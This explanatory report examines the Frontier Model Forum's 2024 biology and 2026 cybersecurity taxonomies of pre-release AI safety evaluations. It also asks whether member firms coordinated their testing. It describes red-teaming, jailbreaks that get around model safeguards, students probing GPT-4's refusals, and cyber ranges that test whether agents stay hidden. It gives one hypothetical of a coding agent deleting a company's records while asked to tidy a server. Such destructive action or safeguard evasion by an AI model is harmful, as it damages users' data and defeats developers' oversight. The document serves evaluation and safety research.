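# The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomies of biosecurity and cybersecurity evaluations

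## The Frontier Model Forum and what its members test for

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation that works on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Six developers support it as members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They test their models before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In December 2024 the Forum published a taxonomy (a classification) of pre-release tests in general and another of biology tests. In February 2026 it published one for cybersecurity.

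The taxonomies only classify tests, but they may be a first step toward coordinating them. Firms that describe their tests in the same words can more easily run the same tests, and they might even divide the work instead of each paying for its own version. Once they had the taxonomies, did the member firms divide the testing, adopt common tests, or continue running similar tests separately with only a common vocabulary?

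### History, money and remit

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*). The Forum said at the time that the two new members had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safety measures into their development process. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six firms in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

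The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so the models that qualify change over time. The comparison may use ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, or tests of dangerous capabilities.

The founders planned more than a glossary. In their joint announcement, available as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised an initial focus on "developing and sharing a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks". They also wanted research that would make "independent, standardized evaluations" possible. Common tests were therefore an original aim of the Forum, and it is fair to judge it by whether the firms got them. The announcement contains no promise to divide the testing among the firms.

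The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Its member firms fund it through fees, and a board with one representative from each firm oversees it. Most board members work on policy or public affairs. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, though it answers government requests for comment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. That pays for a small staff and a programme of meetings but would cover little of the cost of testing six firms' models, so any common testing would have to rely mainly on the firms' own staff and budgets. Since 2025 the Forum has also managed a separate $12 million fund that pays outside researchers.

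The Forum does its technical work in four workstreams, on biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems, and the firms' policies on severe risks. The biology group holds bi-monthly meetings of experts from inside and outside the firms. The Forum drew on those meetings for its taxonomy of biology tests and for two later briefs, one on how much to disclose about such tests and one on when a model's abilities should trigger extra precautions. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* gives the group's aim as developing "shared understandings" of threats, tests and safeguards. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* gives the same aim for cybersecurity and adds developing protocols for assessing what models can do. The cybersecurity group's newest product, from November 2026, is the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a scale for rating how serious it is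 when someone gets around a model's safeguards.

The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* do not require a firm to use the Forum's taxonomies or run the tests it recommends. They do require a firm to disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and to show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. The firm must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and it must take part in the Forum's workshops and contribute money for at least three years.

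Three of the Forum's founders seem to want something firmer than its guidance. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that the three companies plan a separate self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, though the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. They would have less need of a second organisation if the Forum's guidance already had that kind of authority.

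### Two briefs and a report

It is easy to assume that the Forum issued two parallel briefs, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. In fact there are three documents, and the one on cybersecurity is of another kind:

1. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief of 20 December 2024, which covers tests in any field and sorts them by method and purpose.
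2. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief of the same day, in which the Frontier Model Forum sorts biology tests by method and by the knowledge or ability under test.
3. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report of 13 February 2026. The cybersecurity taxonomy is Section 2 of this report and also sorts by method and domain.

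The biology brief contains little beyond its taxonomy, while the cybersecurity taxonomy is part of a longer report on how firms set limits, test against them and choose safeguards. That report belongs to a series on putting such policies into practice and is the first in the series to cover a single field of risk. It was published almost 14 months after the briefs. By early December 2026, the firms had had nearly two years to adopt the biology taxonomy but less than ten months to adopt the cybersecurity one, so a lack of visible response to the cybersecurity taxonomy is less significant.

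### How a developer tests a model before release

The taxonomies classify safety evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI model's capabilities or behaviours that bear on safety. For example, a developer's staff might worry that their new general-purpose model could help someone with little laboratory experience produce a dangerous virus, and run an evaluation to find out.

Member firms begin with a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. It includes the skills and equipment such a person has and the step at which similar people usually fail. Identifying that step is important for the test because help with a step anyone can manage adds little danger. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same search for bottlenecks in cybersecurity, and advises firms to write down their assumptions and revise them as attackers change their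 methods.

All six member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have published a frontier AI framework, a policy on severe risks. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the firm must add scrutiny or safeguards. Amazon's cybersecurity threshold, for example, is reached when a model gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in discovering valuable new software vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it, and Amazon counts only help beyond what public research and tools already offer. How much uplift is "material" remains a matter of judgement, and the Forum acknowledges the same about similar words in other firms' thresholds.

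Next, the staff have to get the model to do its best. A model that fails when asked a bare question may succeed with a better prompt, software tools or extra training. Using these methods is called elicitation, and without it a test may miss an ability that a determined user would find. Even small changes of wording can change a score a lot, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends trying several kinds of prompt for each task. The effort should still fit the threat model. Someone who misuses the model through its ordinary interface has fewer options than a thief who has copied the model, and the Forum warns against simply assuming an adversary with unlimited resources.

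One way to test a model is to split volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other only web search, and ask both to complete some steps of a laboratory protocol. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 10 of 40 succeed without it, the success rates are 30 and 25 per cent, a difference of two people that could easily be chance. If 30 of the 40 had succeeded with the model, the staff would have good reason to think that the threshold was near, although firms usually look at several tests before they decide.

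If the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and tests again to see what harmful help the model still gives. When it releases the model, it publishes a system card, a report that includes the model's safety test results. Citing Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Meserole told the subcommittee that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark of hacking tasks.

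### What a shared taxonomy could lead to

At a minimum, a taxonomy can give firms common terms, so that two firms mean the same thing by "uplift study" and a reader of both their system cards can tell which tests correspond. The clearest public sign that a firm had adopted the Forum's terms would be a citation of a Forum brief in its system card or framework. Weaker signs would be using the Forum's categories as headings or replacing one of the firm's own terms with the Forum's. Using a common term such as "red-teaming", in which experts play the part of an adversary, is not evidence of adoption, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 already reported such exercises in 2023.

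Common tests require more of the firms, because several of them must run the same test, each on its own models. The evidence for this would be the same named test in several system cards. A shared name is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores may not be comparable if one firm gives its model better tools than another does. Firms also adopt good public benchmarks without any help from an industry body, so a shared benchmark points to the Forum only if the firms adopted it through the Forum or cite the Forum as their reason for choosing it.

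Under divided testing, firms take different parts of the work and rely on one another for the rest. One might handle virology and another network intrusion. Firms could also share the work of building tests while each still ran them on its own models, which would be much easier to arrange than sharing the running. Evidence of divided testing would be a system card in which a firm states that it used another member's work in place of its own, or a published plan of who does what. At the end of its biology brief, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would map threat models onto the taxonomy to find gaps in the existing tests. That map would be useful to anyone drawing up such a plan.

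These results don't have to come in order. Firms can run the same benchmark without agreeing on what to call it, or agree on every definition and share nothing else.

### The problem of inference

The Frontier Model Forum built its taxonomies largely from what its member firms were already doing, so the firms' system cards would be expected to match its categories even if no firm had consulted the taxonomies after publication. For the general brief, the Forum drew on the public literature and on safety experts across its membership. The stated purpose of the biology brief was to "document and build a preliminary consensus", and its appendix lists 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 that describe or mention biology tests. Nine of them come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum based its cybersecurity report on discussions among member firms' experts and lists many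 of the firms' own system cards at the end.

A change in a firm's testing is better evidence of the taxonomy's influence. If a firm starts running a new kind of test soon after the Forum described it, the taxonomy may be the cause. In biology, Amazon and Microsoft are the firms to watch, because the appendix contains no document from either. But a firm could also be copying a rival's system card, responding to a government, or replacing tests that its models have become too capable for. A citation of the taxonomy, or a statement by the firm about why it changed its tests, would help decide between these explanations.

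A lack of public evidence is ambiguous as well, because the Forum deliberately keeps part of the exchange private. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief the Forum published in March 2025, distinguishes what firms should tell the public from what only trusted experts should see and what should stay private. That same month, the member firms signed an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, among other things. They may well have learned from one another's tests without any public record of it. It would be harder for them to hide an agreement to divide the testing. If a firm had stopped running certain tests because another member ran them, those tests would disappear from its system cards, and outsiders could notice by comparing the cards from one model to the next.

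## How the 2024 briefs sort evaluations by purpose, method and biological domain

Fully describing a biology test requires labels from both December 2024 briefs. The general brief classifies tests by purpose and method. The biology brief uses nearly the same methods but replaces purpose with domain, the kind of knowledge or ability being tested. If a developer asks virologists to try to get dangerous information out of a finished chatbot, the method is a red-team exercise, the purpose is to evaluate the safeguards, and the domain is hazardous biological knowledge.

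### Purpose

The Frontier Model Forum's general brief lists three purposes for evaluations. One is maximal capability evaluation, in which testers look for the most a model can do, to help the developer decide which safeguards it needs. According to the brief's table, testers should run this evaluation when the model performs best, usually after instruction fine-tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests) and before the developer adds safeguards. They may use any elicitation method that fits the threat model, including fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use other programs or work through a long task.

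The timing matters because a model with safeguards may refuse a question it could have answered, and a tester who counts the refusal as a wrong answer will underestimate the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report on how developers test for dangerous capabilities, recommends keeping a separate version of the model for testing, with weaker safety restrictions. The Forum argues that determined users could reach similar capabilities anyway through simple fine-tuning or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

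A safeguard evaluation tests what harmful help a model can still give after the developer adds safeguards. Developers use it to decide whether they can release the model and whether it needs more protection. The Forum recommends running it after fine-tuning, once the safeguards are in place, and repeating it if the developer changes the safeguards or the mix of training data, fine-tunes the model further, gives it a new tool, or builds it into a larger system. The table has no similar list of reasons to repeat a maximal capability evaluation, although a new tool could just as easily increase a model's maximum capability as weaken its safeguards.

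Testers evaluate safeguards mainly by writing prompts. Developers are more likely to automate these tests, to repeat them exactly and compare models. Some safeguard evaluations are general, such as a search for a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. Others concern one field. In biology, for example, a tester might check how well a model withholds information that would help someone create a new pathogen.

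The remaining purpose is to measure uplift, usually with the two-group design described earlier. In July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had already advised developers to consider measuring the risk a model adds beyond that of existing resources, though it noted that the absolute level of risk is sometimes more important, as with harmful bias. The table in the general brief has columns only for maximal capability and safeguard evaluations, so it does not specify when a developer should run an uplift study or which version of the model participants should have.

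### Method

The methods differ in cost and realism. Benchmarks cost the least to repeat, because every model gets the same questions or tasks and a computer usually scores the answers, though experts sometimes do. In the biology brief, the Frontier Model Forum divides benchmarks into tests of knowledge, tests of capability (such as whether a model can complete a task by itself) and "safeguard evaluations", which check whether a model refuses harmful requests.

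In a red-team exercise, a person can follow up on a partial answer or try another approach when the model refuses. The Forum recommends these exercises for testing safeguards under attack and for finding risks that no one has thought of. Once a red team finds a problem, developers can measure more systematically how common it is. Red-teaming can be automated, but people still did most of it when the Forum wrote the briefs.

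Only a controlled study measures what people achieve. Participants may work at a computer or handle biological materials in a wet lab. These studies take far more time and money than benchmarks. In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum estimated that developers could finish an assessment based mostly on automated benchmarks within days. It suggested that the most realistic studies might work better as an occasional check on the risk from AI in general than as a test of every new model.

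### Domain

The biology brief has four domains:

- Scientific knowledge covers general facts and concepts, including those of biology.
- Scientific reasoning covers research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a figure.
- Hazardous biological knowledge covers the specialised knowledge that someone would need for a particular step in creating a biological threat.
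- Automated processes covers a model's ability to carry out steps of biological research or weapons development by itself, on a computer or in the physical world.

The Forum splits hazardous biological knowledge into six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. A test of any step may cover facts as well as tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that helps people work out why something has failed.

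The four domains combine two distinctions rather than forming a single scale of increasing danger. Hazardous biological knowledge differs from the two scientific domains in subject matter, while automated processes differ from hazardous knowledge because the model has to do the work instead of explaining it. Automated processes would include both a model running a harmless experiment by itself and one carrying out part of a weapons project, so someone who saw only that label in a system card couldn't tell whether the test had involved anything dangerous.

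The Forum said the scheme reflected current tests for large language models, and it expected new kinds of test that would not fit. One possible example is a test of an AI agent combined with specialised biological tools. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that this combination may have capabilities that are not apparent when testers evaluate the agent or the tools alone. A developer could classify such a test under automated processes, but that label would not show that the test covered more than the language model.

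### Placing LAB-Bench and a controlled study

LAB-Bench is a biology benchmark that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. The Forum's April 2025 report lists it among the biology benchmarks that developers commonly use. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original benchmark as covering practical research tasks, including finding information in papers and databases, reading figures, spotting errors in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. The questions are multiple-choice to make grading easier.

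The controlled study is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half could use only the internet and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

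| | LAB-Bench | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Maximal capability, if run before safeguards | Uplift |
| Method | Benchmark | Controlled study |
| Domain | Mainly scientific reasoning | Hazardous biological knowledge |
| Steps | None | Ideation, acquisition, build, release |

The method labels come from the appendix of published tests in the Forum's biology brief. The appendix has no column for domain, so the lower half of the table is based on what each test contains. OpenAI divided the process into five stages, and the Forum includes two of them, magnification and formulation, under "build". OpenAI had no separate tasks for the Forum's design and amplify steps.

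The purpose of an evaluation depends on how a developer uses the benchmark. If a developer runs LAB-Bench on a model without safeguards and tries hard to get its best performance, that is a maximal capability evaluation. The same questions would make a poor safeguard evaluation because a well-protected model should still answer them. A system card that gives only the benchmark's name therefore omits the evaluation's purpose.

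A high score on LAB-Bench means that a model did well by itself on ordinary research questions. These labels are enough to keep readers from the serious mistake of treating that score as a measure of whether someone with little training could use the model to do dangerous work. OpenAI's result does concern people and a dangerous subject, and it compares how well they did with access to the model against how well they did with the internet alone.

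A more recent trial shows that benchmark scores and results from trials with people can differ widely. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on the production of a virus, using harmless materials. They chose the AI models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench section on faulty protocols. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

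That result doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people in either group succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people worse, to 2.62. Under the Forum's scheme, a trial counts as a "controlled study" whether or not it is large enough to settle the question.

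### What the placing leaves out

The Forum's labels don't show how difficult an evaluation is. Laurent and colleagues built a successor to LAB-Bench, with more than 1,900 tasks in similar categories, because models had come close to the top score on parts of the original and had beaten human experts on others. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 per cent lower on the new version, depending on the model and the kind of task. Much of the added difficulty came from more realistic conditions. For example, models had to write answers instead of choosing them, and questions about figures became harder when a model received the whole paper instead of the image, and harder again when it had to find the paper itself. Both versions would be classified the same way in the Forum's scheme, so a reader who knew only the classification could not tell whether a high score was new or whether most leading models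 had reached it long before.

The scheme also has no label for the threat actor, the kind of person who might misuse the model. OpenAI tested both experts and students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher on average than experts without it, while the students' average scores differed by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The expert and student results have identical labels, yet they matter for different capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the thresholds that member firms had set by May 2025. Microsoft's "medium" level concerned help for someone with a doctorate in a related field, whereas OpenAI's "high" level concerned novices with a basic technical background. The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring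 uplift for people with little skill.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists much the same three methods as the Forum and argues for stating whom each test is meant to represent, so that readers can examine the test's assumptions and compare results across systems more meaningfully. This is consistent with the Forum's own general brief, which advises that maximal capability evaluations should start from a specific threat model. The Forum's classification would have reflected that advice if it had included a label for the threat actor.

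The labels also don't indicate what score should cause concern. OpenAI had to choose a threshold for its study, and chose 8 out of 10 for accuracy. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results, while thresholds of 9 and 10 were of little use because so few people reached them on most tasks. OpenAI concluded that the scores were difficult to translate into a well-founded threshold for risk, and that researchers still had to find out how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

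In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum discussed ways to set such a level. A developer could compare novices who use the model with human experts, assuming the danger is acceptable while the novices remain well below expert level. It could also use results from realistic studies to interpret cheaper tests, or ask specialists for a judgement and add a margin for error. The Forum did not choose between them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports that developers differ substantially in how they turn their thresholds into tests. Two firms could therefore run tests with identical labels, get the same score and reach opposite conclusions about safeguards.

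The classification's omission of the threat actor is a more serious fault than its lack of a pass mark, because the same result can be reassuring for one kind of actor and alarming for another. A pass mark depends on the particular test and threat, so it would be unreasonable to expect a classification to include one.

### Where the labels overlap

The Frontier Model Forum uses "safeguard evaluation" in three ways across the two briefs. In the general brief, it is a purpose that a developer could pursue with any suitable method. In the biology brief, it is first a kind of benchmark, then an additional label for tests in any domain run after safeguards are on. The Forum also says that red-team exercises differ from benchmarks partly because they emphasize testing existing safeguards, so it is odd to list safeguard evaluations only under benchmarks.

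Suppose a firm reports that its model passed a safeguard evaluation in biology. Under the general brief's definition, experts could have spent a week attacking the model, or a program could have sent it 500 harmful questions and counted the refusals. If safeguard evaluations are a kind of benchmark, only the second test qualifies. This matters because a model that refuses every question on a fixed list may still answer one of them if a person keeps rephrasing it.

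The biology brief probably uses "safeguard evaluation" inconsistently because it has no axis for purpose. The Forum notes in the brief that developers run many biosafety tests other than safeguard evaluations after a model's later training but before they add safeguards. These tests are effectively maximal capability evaluations, though the brief doesn't call them that. If the Forum had kept purpose as a third axis, it could have used "safeguard evaluation" in one sense throughout.

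An uplift evaluation compares people who have a model with people who don't, and researchers can make that comparison with the model's safeguards on or off. Uplift can therefore overlap with both maximal capability and safeguard evaluations, which differ mainly in whether the safeguards are on. OpenAI tested both conditions in one study. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1 per cent of the experts'.

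This makes the gap between the experts' gain and the students' gain hard to explain. The experts may have benefited more because they knew what to ask, or because their model was less likely to refuse. OpenAI warned against comparing the groups because its students were older and better educated than it had intended. "Uplift study" is the correct label for both halves, but it doesn't show how the models differed. Two separate labels would show this, one for whether the safeguards were on and another for whether the test measured uplift or the model's ability alone.

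Uplift is also hard to separate from its method. In the general brief, uplift studies typically use controlled trials, which are often used for that purpose, so a reader who knows one label can usually guess the other. The Forum's later publications treat the two as interchangeable. Its March 2025 brief on reporting names uplift studies, red-teaming exercises and benchmarks as types of biology evaluation, but a list of research designs later in the brief has "controlled trial" in place of uplift studies. The Forum's brief on thresholds, published two months later, again lists uplift studies as a technique, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming.

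Uplift should still be listed as a separate purpose, because readers need it to understand why one red-team exercise had a control group. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study in which some red teams worked with a language model and others without, to compare the model with existing resources. The Forum's appendix lists two methods for this study, red-teaming and controlled study.

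Four months after the two briefs, the Forum introduced another way of sorting tests. The Frontier Model Forum divided capability assessments according to the argument that their results support:

- In a relative capability assessment, a developer argues that a new model is acceptable because it is no more capable than one already judged safe.
- In a bottleneck assessment, the developer looks for a particular ability that would remove an obstacle to serious harm.
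- In a threat simulation assessment, testers act out a large part of an attack to estimate how much the model would help.

LAB-Bench fits the relative kind of evaluation, and the trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to a threat simulation. The Forum acknowledged that the line between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations is not always precise. It kept the term "maximal capability evaluations" but used it for how testers draw out a model's abilities in a bottleneck assessment, accounting for what different adversaries could do. A firm following the Forum's vocabulary in 2025 had several overlapping sets of terms to choose from, and the Forum did not publish a table showing how they correspond.

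### What the briefs were meant to do

The Forum presented the biology taxonomy as a first step, meant to document current tests and build a "preliminary consensus" on how to describe them. A firm could accept every definition in the brief without agreeing that it should run a controlled study, or that benchmarks alone are insufficient. The general brief has a similarly modest aim, to inform public discussion and help people learn from early work.

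The biology taxonomy has nine subjects, counting the six steps of hazardous biological knowledge separately, and three methods, which makes 27 possible combinations. Firms could have divided the testing by combination, but neither brief assigns work to anyone. The Forum also did not state which combinations every developer should cover or how many tests would be enough, and it left the depth and frequency of testing to later publications.

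## How the 2026 report sorts cybersecurity evaluations

The cybersecurity taxonomy sorts evaluations by method and domain, as the biology brief does, but most of its categories are new. Section 2 of the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report lists five methods instead of three. Both additions test AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. The Forum divides the only main domain, assistance with cyber operations, into six skills. It calls the scheme an "initial taxonomy" and wants it to document current tests and build consensus about them, much as it did in biology.

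### The five methods

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), testers put a model in an isolated computer system with a security puzzle, such as a website with a hidden flaw or a message to decrypt. They usually also give it hacking tools. The Forum mentions Bash, which runs typed commands, and pwntools, a code library for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The model succeeds if it finds a hidden string, the flag, before time runs out, so a computer can score the attempt. Testers can also see which parts of an attack the model handles well and make the puzzles harder as models improve.

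In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model knows exactly what it is looking for, whereas a real intruder in a company's network may have to work out what is worth stealing. The Forum also warns that a model may have seen published solutions during training, in which case its success shows memory more than skill. Developers also equip their models differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

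A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out a multi-step attack. It might have to get into one machine, find a password there, use it to reach a second machine and copy a protected file. Testers can score whether the agent reaches its objective. The Forum considers ranges more realistic than CTFs, though they have the same problem with differing tools. It also acknowledges that ranges may fail to capture real conditions because they have no defenders. A clumsy agent can therefore succeed where a real security team would have noticed it and disabled the account it was using. This is hard to reconcile with the Forum's statement, a few pages later, that range exercises evaluate an agent's ability to "remain hidden". A range could include automatic alarms, but avoiding them would not show that an agent could hide from people.

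The Forum splits cybersecurity benchmarks into the same three kinds as biology benchmarks. Testers count correct answers on knowledge benchmarks, count completed tasks on capability benchmarks, and check how the model responds to potentially harmful requests in safeguard evaluations. The Forum warns of contamination, where benchmark material in a model's training data inflates its score, and saturation, where scores are so high that the benchmark can no longer detect improvement.

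Saturation is probably the more urgent problem, because models are improving so fast at cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, it would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend. A benchmark that takes a year to build may therefore be too easy by the time it is ready.

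The Forum discusses saturation only under benchmarks, but ranges can saturate too. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built. The range, called Zero Energy, was the hardened network of an imaginary company, which produced sensitive commercial research according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) says the designers had planted no route for an attacker to find.

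Red-team exercises work much as they do in biology, except that the testers are security experts. They might ask the model to write an exploit, look for a vulnerability or draft a deceptive email, to find both flaws in the model's own protections and offensive abilities. These exercises have no fixed score. In a later section on testing safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum advises that red-teamers should know both cybersecurity and how to attack AI models, and should test the system as the public will receive it. It adds that outside teams may notice more because they have worked on several firms' models.

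In the 2026 report, controlled trials are studies that compare how well people do on security tasks with and without an AI model. The Forum notes that AI might hinder people as well as help them.

The Forum lists no weaknesses for red-team exercises or controlled trials, and says only that testing led by people can be "more adaptable and nuanced" than automated testing. But another team of experts might find different problems in the same model, and a trial may be too small to detect even a large effect, as the eight-week biology trial was. A developer using this part of the report to choose methods would get adequate warning about the weaknesses of cheap tests but almost none about those of expensive ones.

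### Three stages of testing

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test at three points: before applying any safety measures, after adding safeguards, and as close to release as possible. The first test measures the most the model can do in cybersecurity, and the second measures how much the safeguards reduce that. The third accounts for improvements from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training, so that the results describe the model people will use.

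These stages restore some of the information the biology brief lost by dropping purpose as an axis. A reader who knows that a developer ran a CTF before adding safeguards can tell that the result measures maximum capability. The last stage also partly fills a gap in the Frontier Model Forum's general brief, which didn't specify when to repeat a maximal capability evaluation.

However, a test close to release is hard to interpret, because the model has its safeguards by then and refusals can lower its score. The Forum doesn't tell developers to remove the safeguards for this test. Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 puzzles before safeguards are added and 12 of 40 just before release. Refusals could explain the whole drop, and further training could even have made the underlying model better at hacking. To find out, the developer would have to run the same puzzles on a copy of the final model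 that doesn't refuse.

The vocabulary also changed between the publications. The cybersecurity report uses "mitigation assessment" as the broad term for tests of safeguards and limits "safeguard evaluation" to sending a model potentially harmful prompts and checking the responses. A firm that had adopted the general brief's wider definition of "safeguard evaluation" would now have to change it or use a different one for cybersecurity.

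### One domain and six skills

According to the Forum, cybersecurity evaluations most often focus on "Cyber Operation Assistance", which covers both whether a model can help with an operation and how much it knows about offensive subjects. The Forum lists six skills that developers currently test:

- Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target, from public sources or by examining its network, to find weaknesses and plan an attack.
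- Social engineering is deceiving people into compromising their own security. In a simulated phishing attack, for example, the model might try to persuade someone to download a malicious attachment.
- Malicious code generation is writing software that does harm, such as encrypting a victim's files, stealing data, recording keystrokes or flooding a website with traffic.
- Vulnerability discovery and exploitation is finding flaws and using them. Testers often use public CTF puzzles in cryptography, digital forensics, web security and the analysis of compiled programs.
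- Tool usage is working with common security software, including Metasploit, a program for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
- Network operations cover finding and exploiting weaknesses in a network. In a range, this includes moving from one machine to another and gaining more control over each.

The skills overlap a good deal. The Forum lists network reconnaissance under both reconnaissance and network operations, and an agent needs tools for almost everything it does in a cyber range. A single range exercise might test four of the six skills at once. If a firm reported covering all six, readers could not tell whether it had run six tests or two.

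### What changed from the biology scheme

| | Biology, 2024 | Cybersecurity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks, red-team exercises, controlled studies | The same three, plus CTFs and cyber ranges |
| Kinds of benchmark | Knowledge, capability, safeguard | Knowledge, capability, safeguard |
| Domains | Scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, automated processes | Assistance with cyber operations |
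| Finer division | Six steps in creating a threat | Six skills |
| Work a model does by itself | A domain | Several methods |
| Weaknesses of the methods | None listed | Listed for CTFs, ranges and two kinds of benchmark |

The most important change from the Frontier Model Forum's biology brief is that the cybersecurity report treats whether a model acts by itself as part of the evaluation method. The biology brief mentions tests of agents as one kind of capability benchmark, but mainly places them in a domain called "automated processes". In the cybersecurity report, capture-the-flag challenges, cyber ranges and capability benchmarks test agents, while knowledge benchmarks and safeguard evaluations test what a model knows or how it answers a user.

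The cybersecurity scheme is better than the biology scheme because a developer can test the same subject in two ways. For example, it can ask a model multiple-choice questions about web vulnerabilities and then see whether an agent can exploit one. The cybersecurity scheme classifies these tests under the same skill but different methods, so anyone comparing them can see what changed. The biology scheme would put the second test in a different domain, which would hide its connection to the first.

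The division isn't perfect, because safeguards need testing on agents too. An agent might refuse to explain how to delete a company's records but still delete them when a user asks it to tidy up a server. The Forum's appendix of published tests includes one example, RedCode, a benchmark of risky behaviour by coding agents. The Forum labels it as both a safeguard evaluation and a capability benchmark.

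The Forum has since paid more attention to agents in biology. It wrote in its July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools that the risks may grow as AI systems become better at planning and carrying out complex work across specialised tools and services. It has not revised the biology taxonomy to reflect this.

The Forum doesn't explain why it switched from sorting evaluations by the steps of a threat to sorting them by skill. One likely reason is that the tests were already sorted by skill, since the puzzles in CTF competitions usually have labels such as "cryptography" or "web". Another likely reason is that the order of steps matters less in a cyberattack. Someone making a biological weapon has to acquire materials before growing anything, but an intruder may scan a network from outside, break into one machine and then scan again from inside, using the same skill at several steps.

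Cybersecurity also had well-known lists of attack steps long before the Frontier Model Forum wrote its report. In the section on threat models, the Forum recommends that companies set out the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must take. It refers them to the Cyber Kill Chain, published by the defence company Lockheed Martin, and to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A new list in the taxonomy would mostly have repeated these.

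The disadvantage of sorting by skill is that it doesn't show which steps of an attack have no test. None of the six skills is specific to the last step, such as disrupting a power station once the attacker controls its network, even though the Forum names attacks on critical infrastructure among the outcomes its members worry about. A firm could therefore test every skill on the list without testing that step.

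A map from threats to tests would reveal such gaps. The Forum announced that it would make this map itself for biology, but for cybersecurity it advises companies to "consider explicitly mapping threat models to capability evaluations". Each firm would have to make its own map, and six separate maps would be little help to firms that wanted to divide the testing between them.

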